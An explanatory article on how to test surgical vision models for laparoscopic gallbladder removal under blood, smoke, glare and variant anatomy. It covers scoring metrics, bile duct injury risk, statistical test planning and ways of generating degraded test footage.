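# Robustness testing of surgical vision models under blood, smoke, glare and variant anatomy

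## What surgical vision models do and how the operating field changes the image

Surgical vision models mark instruments, ducts, bleeding vessels and other features in video from an endoscope, the camera surgeons use to see inside the body during keyhole surgery. Developers often train and score these models on footage where such features are fairly easy to see. In real operations, blood covers tissue, smoke fills the cavity, wet surfaces reflect the lamp, and some patients have ducts and vessels that differ from the usual anatomy. Robustness testing measures how much a model's accuracy falls under these conditions and whether the people relying on it can tell.

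Few of these models have reached the market. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) count more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices authorised in the US since 2017, of which only six went through the regulator's panel for general and plastic surgery. They name weak validation as one of the main reasons for the low number.

### The video, the operation and the three tasks

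A laparoscope, the endoscope used in abdominal surgery, is a rigid tube 5 to 12 mm across and 30 to 50 cm long. It enters the body through a sleeve in a small incision. *Endoscopic Imaging Technology Today* (Boese, Wex and colleagues, 2022) describes how a separate lamp sends light down the tube, a stack of glass lenses carries the image back to a camera on the eyepiece, and a processor turns the signal into video for the screen. Robotic systems can instead carry two cameras side by side at the tip, which lets the surgeon see depth. A surgical vision model works on this video. It receives no touch information, and video from a single camera gives it no direct measure of depth.

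Gallbladder removal is the running example. Bile leaves the liver through the common hepatic duct. The gallbladder stores some of it and empties through a short side branch, the cystic duct. The two ducts join to form the common bile duct, which runs to the intestine. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery and leave the other ducts and vessels intact.

To be sure of cutting the right duct, surgeons aim for the critical view of safety (CVS). Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky (2025), in *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, give its three conditions:

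- The hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the liver, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
- The lower third of the gallbladder is free of the cystic plate, the sheet of tissue that joins it to the liver.
- Two structures, and only two, enter the gallbladder.

Models for this kind of surgery do one or more of three jobs. Instrument models find the tools. Other software can use this to work out which step the operation has reached. For example, a clip applier coming into view suggests that the surgeon is about to close a duct. Anatomy models mark organs, ducts and vessels, and could outline the common bile duct before anyone clips it. Bleeding models mark blood or its source, and could warn of a vessel leaking at the edge of the picture while the surgeon is looking at the middle.

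Surgeons seem to want AI assistance with recognising anatomy most. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, showed 53 surgeons footage of five kinds of assistance. The mean usefulness score was 4.57 for anatomy recognition, 4.45 for risk detection and 3.36 for recognising the step of the operation. Nearly four in five of the surgeons had never used such a tool while operating, so the scores mostly reflect how useful they expect the tools to be.

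### How testers score the output

A model can locate an object coarsely through detection, which draws a box around it or puts a point on it, or finely through segmentation, which labels every pixel that belongs to it. A box is enough to show that a grasper is in view, but not to keep a blade off a duct, because a box around a slanting duct also includes a good deal of other tissue.

The usual score for segmentation is the Dice score (DSC), which compares the model's mask with a reference mask that people have drawn. Let TP be the pixels in both masks, FP the pixels only the model marked, and FN the pixels it missed. Then:

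DSC = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Intersection over union (IoU) uses the same counts without the doubling:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The Dice similarity coefficient (DSC) and intersection over union (IoU) both range from 0 to 1. For a single mask, either can be calculated from the other using the formula in *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021): IoU = DSC / (2 − DSC).

A stretch of cystic duct 6 pixels wide and 50 long contains 300 pixels. If a model draws a mask of exactly the right shape but 2 pixels too far to one side, the mask covers 200 of those pixels, misses 100, and includes 100 that are not duct. The DSC is 400/600, or 0.67, and the IoU is 200/400, or 0.50. The same 2-pixel shift on an instrument shaft 60 pixels wide gives a DSC of 0.97. A DSC therefore means little unless the reader knows the object's size, because the same error lowers the score more for a thin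 duct than for a wide instrument.

Normalised surface distance (NSD) measures how closely the predicted outline matches the true one. The tester sets a tolerance, then measures the length of the predicted boundary that lies within that distance of the true boundary, and the length of the true boundary that lies within that distance of the predicted one. NSD is the sum of these two lengths divided by the total length of both boundaries. *Large-Vocabulary Segmentation for Medical Images with Text Prompts* (2023) gives the formal definition. The misplaced duct mask scores a perfect 1 with a tolerance of 2 pixels, but only about 0.1 with a tolerance of 1 pixel.

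The NSD therefore depends on the tolerance. In *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019*, which reports a competition on 10,040 images from 30 bowel operations, Roß, Reinke and colleagues (2020) had five people annotate the same 100 images and used their disagreement to set a tolerance of 13 pixels. That is defensible for instruments but would be useless for the 6-pixel duct, because a mask lying wholly beside the duct, with a DSC of 0, could still have an NSD of 1.

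Average precision is the usual score for detection. A detector attaches a confidence to each box. The tester lowers the confidence threshold step by step, each time calculating precision (the share of boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found). Average precision is the area under the curve of these pairs, and mean average precision is its mean over object types. A detection counts as right if its IoU with the reference passes a cut-off. Roß and colleagues used 0.3, which is lenient enough that the misplaced duct mask would easily pass. Every team in their competition reached at least 0.94 on this measure, but the winning masks averaged a DSC of only 0.45 when more than three instruments were in view.

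A metric's name also needs checking, because it may not match the formula. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) traced one version of "mean average precision" to a well-known 2018 competition on cell images, which used the formula for IoU as "precision". Later papers copied this definition.

### Where the bad images come from

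Electrosurgical instruments cut and seal tissue by heating it, which produces a smoke of vapour and fine particles. During keyhole surgery the abdomen is a closed space full of gas, so the smoke stays there until someone vents it. Dissection causes bleeding, and inflamed tissue bleeds more because it tears easily. Blood hides what is under it, stains nearby tissue, and darkens the image by absorbing light.

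Glare occurs because the endoscope's light leaves the tube right beside the lens, so wet tissue or polished steel reflects it straight back, leaving white patches with no detail. Low light affects the far side of the cavity, where little of the lamp's light reaches. The camera compensates by raising its sensitivity, which adds noise. Lens soiling happens when blood or fat splashes the tip, or when a cold lens fogs in a warm, damp abdomen. Instruments overlap because several of them converge on one small target while the camera views it from a single position.

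Blood, smoke, glare and variant anatomy can all lower a model's score, but they do so in three different ways, and a tester who treats them as the same problem will draw the wrong conclusion.

Surgical vision models can fail for three reasons. The first is distribution shift, in which the duct is still visible, for example through thin smoke, but the image no longer resembles the training images. More varied training can fix this. The second is missing information. If a pool of blood covers the duct, nobody can outline it from that frame, and no amount of training will change that. The best a model can do is give no answer, or a clearly uncertain one, until the surgeon has rinsed the field or wiped the lens. The third is variant anatomy. Even when the image is sharp and well lit, the model may be wrong because this patient's ducts join in a way that was rare or absent in the training set.

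For *SegSTRONG-C* (2024), Ding, Zhang and colleagues replayed identical robot movements over animal tissue, first in clean conditions and then with fake blood, a dimmed lamp, or fog to simulate smoke. A standard segmentation network trained only on clean video had a Dice similarity coefficient (DSC) of 0.94 on clean test video and 0.66 in smoke. Retraining it on smoky video raised the smoke score to 0.87, so roughly three-quarters of the loss came from the network's unfamiliarity with smoke.

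When Ding and colleagues also randomly varied the colours and geometry of the training images, the smoke-trained network recovered to 0.94, so the remaining quarter was not lost information. The same method reached only 0.87 in dim light, against 0.96 for clean video. These tests used instruments in a mock-up and only three test sequences, and results may well differ for anatomy under real blood.

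The type of error also varied with the condition. Smoke made the networks mark tools where there were none, since pale haze resembles metal, while blood and darkness made them miss tools that were there.

Inflammation can cause all three kinds of failure. It changes the colour and texture of tissue, causes bleeding that hides structures, and leaves scar tissue that pulls structures out of place. A single acutely inflamed gallbladder can produce all three failures within a few minutes.

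### Bile duct injury

The most feared accident in this operation is damage to the common bile duct or another duct that drains the liver. It can lead to infection, scarring of the duct, repeated operations and death. Abdallah and colleagues put major injuries at 0.1% of planned operations and 0.3% of emergency ones, and injuries of every grade at 0.4% and 0.8%. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.15–0.36% for major injuries and 0.4–1.5% when lesser injuries and leaks are included. The estimates differ mostly because the papers define injury differently. With 300,000 to 750,000 gallbladder removals a year in the United States, even a 0.2% rate would mean 600 to 1,500 major injuries.

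The best-known explanation of laparoscopic bile duct injuries comes from Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), who reviewed the records of 252 injuries, with unedited video for 22 of them, in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*. They judged the primary cause to be a perceptual illusion in 97% of cases and a fault of technical skill in 3%. In the most common pattern, which made up 61% of cases, the surgeon deliberately cut the common bile duct, believing it was the cystic duct. The gallbladder was stuck against the common duct and hid the cystic duct, so the common duct appeared to run straight into the gallbladder.

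In 75% of cases, the illusion persisted and the surgeon finished the operation without suspecting that anything was wrong. Sixty patients had a routine X-ray of the ducts during surgery. The injury or the mistake behind it was visible on 43 of those X-rays, but surgeons read only nine of the 43 correctly.

Way and colleagues' figure of 97% rests on a broad definition of misperception, which includes both mistaking one duct for another and injuring an unseen duct that the surgeon believed to be a safe distance away. A narrower definition would give a lower figure, and Abdallah and colleagues quote a range of 71–97% across studies. Way's patients were referred after their injuries, so the series can't be used to estimate how often the same illusion occurs without causing harm. Still, I see no way to read the data as showing that poor manual skill is the main problem.

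The CVS's ability to prevent these injuries is less certain than its standing among surgeons suggests. Abdallah and colleagues call the evidence strong. In *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, Burns, Connor and colleagues (2025) pooled 31 studies and found no statistical link between the CVS and fewer injuries. However, only four of those studies had examined the CVS, and injuries are so rare that two of the four had too few to compare. In another of the four, only 12.4% of operation notes described the view correctly, so a note that mentions the CVS is poor evidence that the surgeon obtained it.

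The risk of bile duct injury is higher in difficult operations. Burns and colleagues found that acute inflammation of the gallbladder multiplied the odds of injury by 1.74. Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, used the records of 737,908 older Americans and counted only injuries that needed surgical reconstruction. The rate after laparoscopic surgery was 0.15% in the lowest-risk third of patients and 0.33% in the highest-risk third. Burns and colleagues also cite an odds ratio of 16.56 for aberrant ducts, but it comes from one study of 1,289 patients with about eight injuries, and its confidence interval runs from 3 to 84.

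A second opinion about which duct is which is most useful to surgeons when the gallbladder is difficult, but Cosma and colleagues report that these cases are underrepresented in the published datasets, so models have had less chance to learn from them. An average score can then hide poor performance. Reinke, Li and colleagues show an example in which the mean DSC over all frames looks respectable, but the score in the two most important and complex phases of the operation is far lower.

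A surgical scene can be hard to interpret even without smoke or blood. In the videos of the most common injury, Way and colleagues saw no extensive inflammation masking the anatomy. The view was often good, but the surgeon misread it. A test using only degraded images would miss those cases. The reference masks might also be wrong, because the people who draw them see the same image the surgeon saw. If they misread it in the same way, a model that repeats their mistake will be scored as correct.

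## Planning the test: conditions, harmful errors, scoring and sample size

A tester who has already seen the results can often find a way of averaging them that favours one model. In a paper on validation practice that first appeared in November 2025, Reinke and colleagues re-ranked ten models from the bowel-surgery instrument competition run by Roß's team. They kept the models' output the same and changed only the order of averaging, for example by averaging over all frames at once, within each operation first, or within each phase of surgery first. The competition's winner lost first place in 80% of the new rankings. Each of these methods is defensible, so the tester has to choose one before running the model.

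A written plan fixes that choice and several others. It specifies the model's purpose, the conditions it will encounter, the harm each kind of error could cause, the pass limits, the scores and the number of operations in the test.

### What published tests leave out

Reinke and colleagues used a Delphi process to agree on their list of 18 common pitfalls. In this process, experts answer questionnaires separately, see the group's feedback and revise their answers. The panel grew from 60 to 92 people over six rounds, and 46% to 70% of them took part in each round. About three-quarters had a technical background and under a third a clinical one. Six of the pitfalls concern data (for example, unrepresentative footage or the same patient in both training and test sets), seven concern the choice and set-up of metrics, and five concern averaging and reporting. The panel also agreed on 124 recommendations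 for avoiding or handling the pitfalls.

To see how common the pitfalls are, the team screened the surgical papers from the 2023 and 2025 meetings of MICCAI, the leading conference on medical image computing.

| | 2023 (46 papers) | 2025 (89 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of test videos | 22 | 10 |
| Smallest test set | 2 videos | 1 video |
| Stated that the test set stayed untouched during development | 47% | 22% |
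| Accounted for related frames, where the data had them | 5% | 1% |
| Used a metric for behaviour over time | 1 paper | 7 papers |
| Left the averaging method unclear or unstated | 66% | 58% |
| Gave no human or clinical benchmark for the scores | 80% | 73% |
| Reported confidence intervals | 1 paper | 1 paper |

Some of these figures reflect what teams reported rather than how they tested. In two-thirds of the 2023 papers with related frames, the screeners could not tell whether the team had dealt with the problem. Two people independently read each 2023 paper, but only one person screened the 2025 papers, so the fall from 47% to 22% may be partly due to a stricter reader. The figures for confidence intervals depend less on the reader's judgement, because a screener only has to check whether the paper prints them.

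### Intended use and expected conditions

The plan begins with a statement of which operation the model is for, when it runs, who looks at the output and what that person does with it. For example, an overlay for laparoscopic gallbladder removal might colour the cystic duct green and the common bile duct red. It runs while the surgeon clears the hepatocystic triangle and switches off at the first clip. The surgeon treats it as a second opinion and still has to obtain the critical view of safety. The statement of use determines which frames count in the test. Footage of the camera going in or the gallbladder coming out in a bag does not count, because the overlay is not in use then.

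Medical AI has failed before because its tests did not match its use. Reinke and colleagues cite two examples. Google Health's system for diabetic eye disease was highly accurate on stored images but had trouble in clinics, partly because of the conditions in which staff took the pictures. Software that finds polyps during colonoscopy had improved detection scores, but in a trial in community practice it lengthened the procedure without raising the detection of clinically relevant growths.

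The next step is to list the test conditions. Reinke and colleagues report how often visual problems appeared in 2,231 annotated competition frames from ten bowel operations: reflections in 98% of frames, blood in 79%, smoke in 31%, underexposure in 19% and crossing instruments in 12%. Only 5% had few or no such problems. For the duct overlay, the tester would add a soiled lens, acute inflammation, scarring and variant ducts. Variant ducts need a separate count because each type is rare.

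Each condition also needs a severity grade, which is more useful if it's based on how much of the duct surgeons can still see. Smoke density and blood area are easy to measure, but they don't distinguish a duct that is hard to see from one that nobody can see. At grade 1 the whole duct is visible through the disturbance, at grade 2 part of it is hidden, and at grade 3 surgeons can't locate it in the frame. Two surgeons who have not seen the model's output assign the grades. The model should still mark the visible duct at grades 1 and 2. At grade 3 it should mark nothing, so the tester counts how often it does so instead of calculating a Dice score (DSC).

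The plan should also forbid excluding frames for poor image quality. In the 2023 screening, 17% of papers left out part of their data, and it was unclear whether another 41% did.

### Harmful errors and pass limits

Errors of the same size can do different amounts of harm. If the overlay colours a strip of fat red, the surgeon loses some time and perhaps some trust in the overlay. If it leaves the common bile duct uncoloured, a surgeon who relies on it may assume the tissue is safe to cut. The worst error is to colour the common bile duct green, as if it were the cystic duct. That would confirm the illusion behind most of the injuries in Way's series, just as the surgeon is deciding where to put the clip.

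A swap barely changes an overlap score. Twenty seconds of swapped colours in a ten-minute dissection is 3% of the frames, so the average DSC falls by 0.03 at most. The tester therefore has to count swaps separately, once per operation. Because the illusion that misleads the surgeon can also mislead annotators, the reference for that count should come from footage recorded after full dissection or from an X-ray of the ducts.

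Pass limits express these harms as numbers. The Delphi panel advises tying each limit to a clinical decision, fixing it in advance, and naming failures that rule out use whatever the averages are. In the panel's example, finding nearly every positive event matters most. Ranking the models alone would have produced a winner, even though the most accurate model falls short of the required 95% sensitivity and no candidate meets both clinical limits.

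A limit also needs a baseline, which is the score a system would get without using the image. Reinke and colleagues tested models on finding the time of an event in surgical video clips, counting an answer as right if it fell within five seconds. The best model scored 43%, while a language model given only the text of the question scored 21%. For a duct overlay, the equivalent baseline is the same shape drawn in every patient, placed where the duct usually lies. A model that barely outscores this shape in heavy smoke has probably stopped using the image.

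Even after the limits are set, a tester can undermine them by adjusting the model's confidence threshold on the test footage until the model passes. Any tuning must therefore use footage from other patients.

### Scores for video

The definitions of DSC and normalised surface distance (NSD) carry over from single images, but the plan has to specify the settings. For the overlay, NSD is the better main score because the outline matters most. Its tolerance should be based on how far surgeons' outlines of the duct differ. The plan should also specify frame rate and resolution. Reinke and colleagues found that the scores of one unchanged model shifted noticeably when they ran it on the same gallbladder operations at one, three and five frames a second, and at three resolutions.

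Scores for single frames don't reflect the order in which errors occur. Suppose an overlay running at 25 frames a second is wrong in 5% of frames, or 75 frames a minute. Its accuracy is 95% whether those errors are isolated or consecutive. If they are isolated, the outline blinks 75 times a minute, and most surgeons would soon switch it off. If they are consecutive, the outline disappears for three seconds, possibly just before the surgeon applies a clip.

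The simplest measure of flicker is the number of label changes per minute. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (Athreya, Melehy and colleagues, 2026) used it on 71 recordings of a camera passing through the abdominal wall at the start of keyhole surgery. The model divides the circular image into 28 sectors and labels the tissue in each. Smoothing the output over time and between neighbouring sectors cut label changes from 66.2 to 19.5 per sector per minute, and accuracy rose from 0.600 to 0.646.

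However, Athreya and colleagues warn that strong smoothing constraints can erase real but brief changes, so they also measured the model's error in timing the first appearance of the innermost layer. Their method used later frames to correct earlier ones, which a live overlay could do only by waiting for those later frames. A limit on flicker therefore needs to be paired with a limit on delay, or a developer can meet the flicker limit by making the overlay lag.

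Counting label changes is a poor way to measure how much an outline wobbles between frames without disappearing. In *SASVi*, Sivakumar, Frisch and colleagues (2025) compared each mask with the next one in videos of gallbladder and cataract surgery. Direct overlap between successive masks is easy to calculate but ignores the image, so a mask that stays still scores perfectly even when the tissue moves. They therefore also estimated the motion between the two frames, shifted the earlier mask to match, and then measured the overlap. Drifting smoke probably distorts the motion estimate, so testers should check the video before attributing a low score on smoky footage to the model.

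If annotators have labelled every frame in a clip, the tester can use video consistency instead. *Unified Video Dense Prediction from Disjoint Data* (2026) defines this as the share of pixels whose predicted label stays constant, among those whose true label stays constant over a set number of frames. A model that labels the common bile duct as the cystic duct in every frame would therefore get a perfect score. The same is true of the motion-corrected overlap, so neither score can replace checking whether the labels are correct.

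*Stabilizing Temporal Inference Dynamics for Online Surgical Phase Recognition* (2026) proposes an index meant to capture both correctness and stability in models that name the current phase of an operation. The Edit Score, a common measure, is flawed because it compares the order of the phases and ignores their length. Suppose the true sequence is five frames of phase A, four of B and three of C. A model that outputs A throughout gets 5 of the 12 frames right and one that jumps between phases almost every frame gets 2 right, yet both have an Edit Score of 33.3. The proposed index adds up the share of wrong frames in each unbroken run of one predicted label, then divides by the number of true phases. Lower is better, and the index is about 0.2 for the steady model and 2.5 for the jumping one. The steady model still scores fairly well, even though it never leaves phase A.

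### Why frames from one operation are not independent

A sample of 20,000 test frames is effectively smaller if the frames come from only 40 operations, because each group of 500 shares the same patient, surgeon, camera and state of inflammation. A model that misreads a patient's duct in one frame will probably misread it in the next, so the second frame adds little information.

Statisticians measure this likeness with the intracluster correlation, ρ. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* defines it as the variance between clusters (here, operations) divided by the total variance. ρ is 0 when frames from one operation are no more alike than frames from different operations, and 1 when all frames from an operation give the same score, so that one frame per operation would be enough.

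The design effect is the factor by which this correlation inflates the variance of an average. For m frames per operation, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 500 frames per operation and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.5 = 250.5. The 20,000 frames therefore provide only as much information as about 20,000 / 250.5 ≈ 80 independent frames, or two per operation.

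More frames from the same patients barely increase the effective sample size. At 1,000 frames per operation, the total is still equivalent to about 80 independent frames. Doubling the number of operations to 80 raises that to 160. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* applies the same reasoning to a national health survey, where the clusters were places, and concludes that adding places is more efficient than examining more people in each.

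Ten frames from each of the 40 operations provide about as much information as 73 independent frames. This is nearly as much as all 500 frames from each operation would provide, and annotators draw only 400 masks instead of 20,000. The ten frames should be spread across the dissection because neighbouring frames are almost identical, although the formula treats any two frames from the same operation as equally similar.

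Shared patients can distort results more when they appear in both the training and test sets. Reinke and colleagues trained a standard segmentation network on competition frames split at random, so most patients had frames in both sets. The DSC was 0.74 on the test frames but 0.55 on patients who were not in the training data. The plan should assign all of a patient's frames to the same set.

### Resampling patients and pairing conditions

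A confidence interval shows how much a score might have changed if the tester had filmed other patients. The usual way to calculate one is the bootstrap. For 40 operations, a computer draws 40 at random from the list, putting each back after drawing it, so some are drawn more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score from all the frames of the drawn operations and repeats the process at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The common mistake is to draw frames instead of operations, which treats every frame as a new patient.

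Reinke and colleagues measured how much that mistake narrows the intervals. For the ten bowel operations, resampling operations and then frames within them gave intervals 2.3 times as wide for DSC and 2.1 times as wide for NSD as resampling frames alone. For a model that names surgical actions in 45 gallbladder operations, the intervals were 7.2 times as wide for one accuracy measure and 13.3 times as wide for mean average precision.

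The factor of 13.3 probably has more than one cause. Even if all of the roughly 88 frames in each video were identical, correlation between frames could widen an interval only about ninefold. The rest may come from the metric, which averages over 100 kinds of action, many of which are missing from any given video.

The instrument result gives a rough value for ρ. An interval 2.3 times as wide implies a design effect of about 5.3, which, with about 223 frames per operation, gives a ρ near 0.02. At that value, the 20,000 frames in the example would be equivalent to about 1,800 independent frames rather than 80. For ducts, ρ is probably higher, because a patient's anatomy and inflammation stay the same throughout the operation while instruments enter and leave the view. The difference between 80 and 1,800 is large enough to justify estimating ρ from a small pilot before fixing the sample size.

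*Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) also reports that resampling individual slices of heart and brain scans gave narrower intervals than resampling patients. Some public image collections have no patient labels, but a tester can still group the frames. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) sorted 681 colonoscopy images into 273 video sequences from the images alone, then resampled the sequences as a check.

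The plan should state which version of the bootstrap it uses. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, simulated thousands of test sets from 24 medical imaging tasks and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The "basic" version was usually the least reliable. BCa, a more elaborate version, did well in many settings but failed badly for medians. The percentile version described above is a reasonable default for an average. Reliable intervals needed between a few dozen and several thousand cases, depending on the task and the score. By that standard, even the wider intervals from ten bowel operations are probably too narrow.

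Robustness tests measure the difference in scores between conditions, and testing the same operations in both conditions can reduce the margin of error. The tester scores each operation clean and stressed, subtracts one score from the other, and resamples the differences by patient. Suppose DSC varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both conditions, and the two scores for a patient correlate at 0.8. The margin of error on the drop in DSC is about ±0.07 with 40 operations filmed clean and 40 others filmed in smoke, but about ±0.03 with the same 40 operations in both conditions.

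*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) applies this method to two versions of an X-ray editing model. The versions differed by 1.7 percentage points, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.8 from 5,000 resamples of patients. Readers could not have calculated that interval from separate intervals for the two versions.

Adding artificial smoke to a clean frame gives a pair of images that differ only in the smoke. Clear and smoky frames from real footage are less closely matched, because smoke appears mostly while the surgeon is using the electrosurgical hook, and that part of the operation may be harder anyway. With real footage, the tester should compare clear and smoky stretches from the same phase of the operation.

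### How an average hides the critical phase

In a 50-minute recording, dissecting the triangle and clipping might take 8 minutes. If a model that marks organs and ducts has a mean DSC of 0.40 in those 8 minutes and 0.88 in the other 42, its mean over all frames is (42 × 0.88 + 8 × 0.40) / 50 = 0.80. A second model with a DSC of 0.75 throughout would rank below the first, although its DSC is almost twice as high in the minutes when the surgeon could cut the wrong duct.

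Averaging over frames also gives longer operations more weight, so a difficult 90-minute case counts three times as much as an easy 30-minute one. The Delphi panel recommends scoring each operation and then averaging the scores, which suits a claim about patients. The 2023 screening found no paper that considered clinical relevance when averaging, and only 28% of papers broke down their results by factors that might matter, such as image quality or object size.

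When Reinke and colleagues split the results of seven instrument models by visual condition, the median DSC was 0.34 lower in frames with crossing instruments than over all frames, and 0.52 lower for one model. Smoke and motion caused smaller drops. Comparing against all frames understates the effect of common conditions. Blood, for example, was present in 79% of the frames, so the overall figure mostly reflects performance on frames with blood. Comparing frames with and without blood within the same operations would be a fairer test.

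The plan should also require a result for the worst group, because a model that is safe on average may not be safe for a patient with an acutely inflamed gallbladder. Even if ten groups have the same true performance, one will come last by chance, and results vary most in the smallest groups. The tester therefore has to name the groups beforehand, give each a minimum number of operations and report an uncertainty interval with each result. Adding difficult cases to fill these groups makes the test set unrepresentative of ordinary practice, so its overall mean should not be presented as an estimate of performance in ordinary practice.

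### How many operations

The margin of error for an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of operations. If DSC varies between patients with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 35 operations give a margin of ±0.05 and about 220 give ±0.02. Ten operations, the median in the 2025 papers, give roughly ±0.11, which is too wide to detect a moderate drop in DSC in smoke.

Testing for rare, dangerous errors takes far more operations. If a test finds none, the rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If p is the true chance of failure in one operation, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n when n is above about 30. After 300 operations without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

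Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to apply the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. They re-examined well-known series of laparoscopic appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which had recorded a major vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

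In this rule, n is the number of operations. If there are no swaps in 40 operations, the upper bound on the swap rate is about 7%, however many thousands of frames the operations contain. The bound for a subgroup depends only on the subgroup's own size, so if 30 of 300 patients had severe inflammation and there were no swaps in their operations, the test rules out only swap rates above about 10% for that subgroup.

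The table gives a complete plan for testing the duct overlay. The limits are invented for illustration, and a real team would have to agree on its own limits with surgeons.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Second opinion on which duct is which, from the start of triangle dissection to the first clip; gives no advice on where to cut |
| Conditions | Blood, smoke, glare, low light, soiled lens, crossing instruments, acute inflammation, scarring, variant ducts |
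| Severity | Grades 0 (clean) to 3 (duct not visible), set by two surgeons who have not seen the output |
| Gravest error | Common bile duct coloured green for one second or more in the last minute before the first clip |
| Limit on gravest error | None in 300 operations |
| Outline | Mean NSD at least 0.80 on clean footage; paired drop at grades 1 and 2 no more than 0.10, judged at the unfavourable end of the 95% interval |
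| Hidden duct (grade 3) | Any duct colour in no more than 5% of frames |
| Stability | No more than 6 label changes a minute while the duct is in view; delay no more than half a second |
| Worst group | At least 30 operations in each named group; each group has to meet the outline limits |
| Footage | 300 operations from hospitals that supplied no training data; 10 frames from each for masks, and the whole last minute for swaps |
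| Reference for duct identity | Later footage after full dissection, or an X-ray of the ducts |
| Analysis | Average within each operation, then across operations; percentile bootstrap by patient |

An upper bound of 1% is still well above the 0.1% to 0.3% rate of major bile duct injury, the injury the overlay is meant to prevent. To show that swaps are rarer than 0.3%, a team would need 1,000 operations without one, and to show that they are rarer than 0.1%, it would need 3,000. A swap doesn't always lead to injury, because the surgeon may notice and ignore it, but how often surgeons do so has to be measured separately.

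The limit of no swaps in 300 operations would also fail many good models. A model with a true swap rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance. Allowing one swap in about 475 operations supports the same claim of a rate below 1% and raises the chance for the 0.2% model to about 75%. The team has to choose between the two rules before the first operation, because extending the test after a swap at operation 290, for example, would give the model a second chance that the calculation does not include.

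## Making test footage with smoke, blood and glare

The plan for the duct overlay calls for smoke, blood and glare at several levels of severity. Ideally, each degraded frame also has a matching clean version and a reference mask made without guesswork. No single method provides all of this, so testers usually need at least two.

| Method | What goes in | How the tester sets severity | Matching clean image | True mask | How it misleads |
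|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital filter | A clean frame and a formula for blur, noise or haze | A setting, usually 1 to 5 | Exact | Same as for the clean frame | The setting may say little about what a surgeon can still see |
| Physics-based overlay | Clean video plus simulated smoke, blood or glare | Density, or share of the target hidden | Exact | Same as for the clean frame, including hidden parts | Wrong lighting or movement; the tissue does not react |
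| Generative model | Training footage, often with a label map or tool path | Through the input, with loose control | Usually none | The label map, if the output follows it | Invented anatomy, misplaced labels |
| Physical staging | A phantom or animal tissue, fake blood, fog, a dimmed lamp | Amount of fluid or fog, lamp setting | Only if a robot repeats the movement | Drawn on the clean run | Silicone and dead tissue look and bleed differently |
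| Selection from real operations | Recorded video and people to pick frames | Surgeons grade each frame | A near match from moments earlier | Drawn by hand, with hidden parts guessed | Uneven picking; bad views cluster in hard phases |

Filters and overlays can't turn ordinary ducts into variant ones, which have to come from real patients.

### Digital filters

Most filter sets for endoscopy borrow from software made for ordinary photographs. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Endoscopic Depth Estimation with Synthetically Corrupted Data*, applied 16 filters at five severities to video of pig abdomens to test models that estimate depth. They took the severity settings from a general image library and weakened only the spatter filter.

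Their brightening filter shows why such settings need checking. One model's relative depth error fell from 0.069 on clean frames to 0.063 at severity 2, and was only 0.070 at severity 5, so severity 5 for brightness is a much easier test than severity 5 for blur. *Robust Federated Anomaly Detection Using Dual-Signal Autoencoders* (2025) uses a library written for endoscopy, with 16 functions that include reflections and lens distortion, but its severity scale also runs from 1 to 5.

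A newer suite, Endo-C6, has six corruptions: defocus, haze, sensor noise, motion blur, smoke and packet loss (data lost in transmission). Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos*, used each at severity 5 to test three models that match video to written descriptions. On gallbladder operations, the models identified the phase correctly 39–44% of the time in clean video and about 7% of the time in smoke. Haze reduced accuracy less, to 22–38%. Random guessing among the seven phases would score 14%, so in smoke the models were probably giving most of the video the same wrong label. The gallbladder test set has only five videos, and the tests used a single extreme severity, so they can't establish how much smoke it takes before a model starts to fail.

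Rashid and colleagues also compared corrupting half the frames with corrupting all of them. Accuracy was lower when all frames were corrupted, and the difference was largest for motion blur, packet loss and smoke. Duration is therefore part of severity, and a test plan should state how many seconds a disturbance lasts as well as how dense it is.

### The smoke equation

Physics-based overlays of smoke start from an equation for outdoor haze, which Sheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *SurgiATM*, adapt to surgery:

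I = J·t + A(1 − t)

- I is the brightness of a pixel in the smoky image, from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
- J is the brightness the same pixel would have without smoke.
- t is the transmission, the share of light from the tissue that gets through the smoke to the camera. It is 1 in clear air and 0 in opaque smoke.
- A is the brightness of the smoke itself, which comes from lamplight that the smoke scatters into the lens.

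The equation applies separately to red, green and blue. With t = 0.5 and A = 0.9, a pixel of 0.30 becomes 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.60, and a pixel of 0.60 becomes 0.75. Both are brighter, but the difference between them has halved from 0.30 to 0.15.

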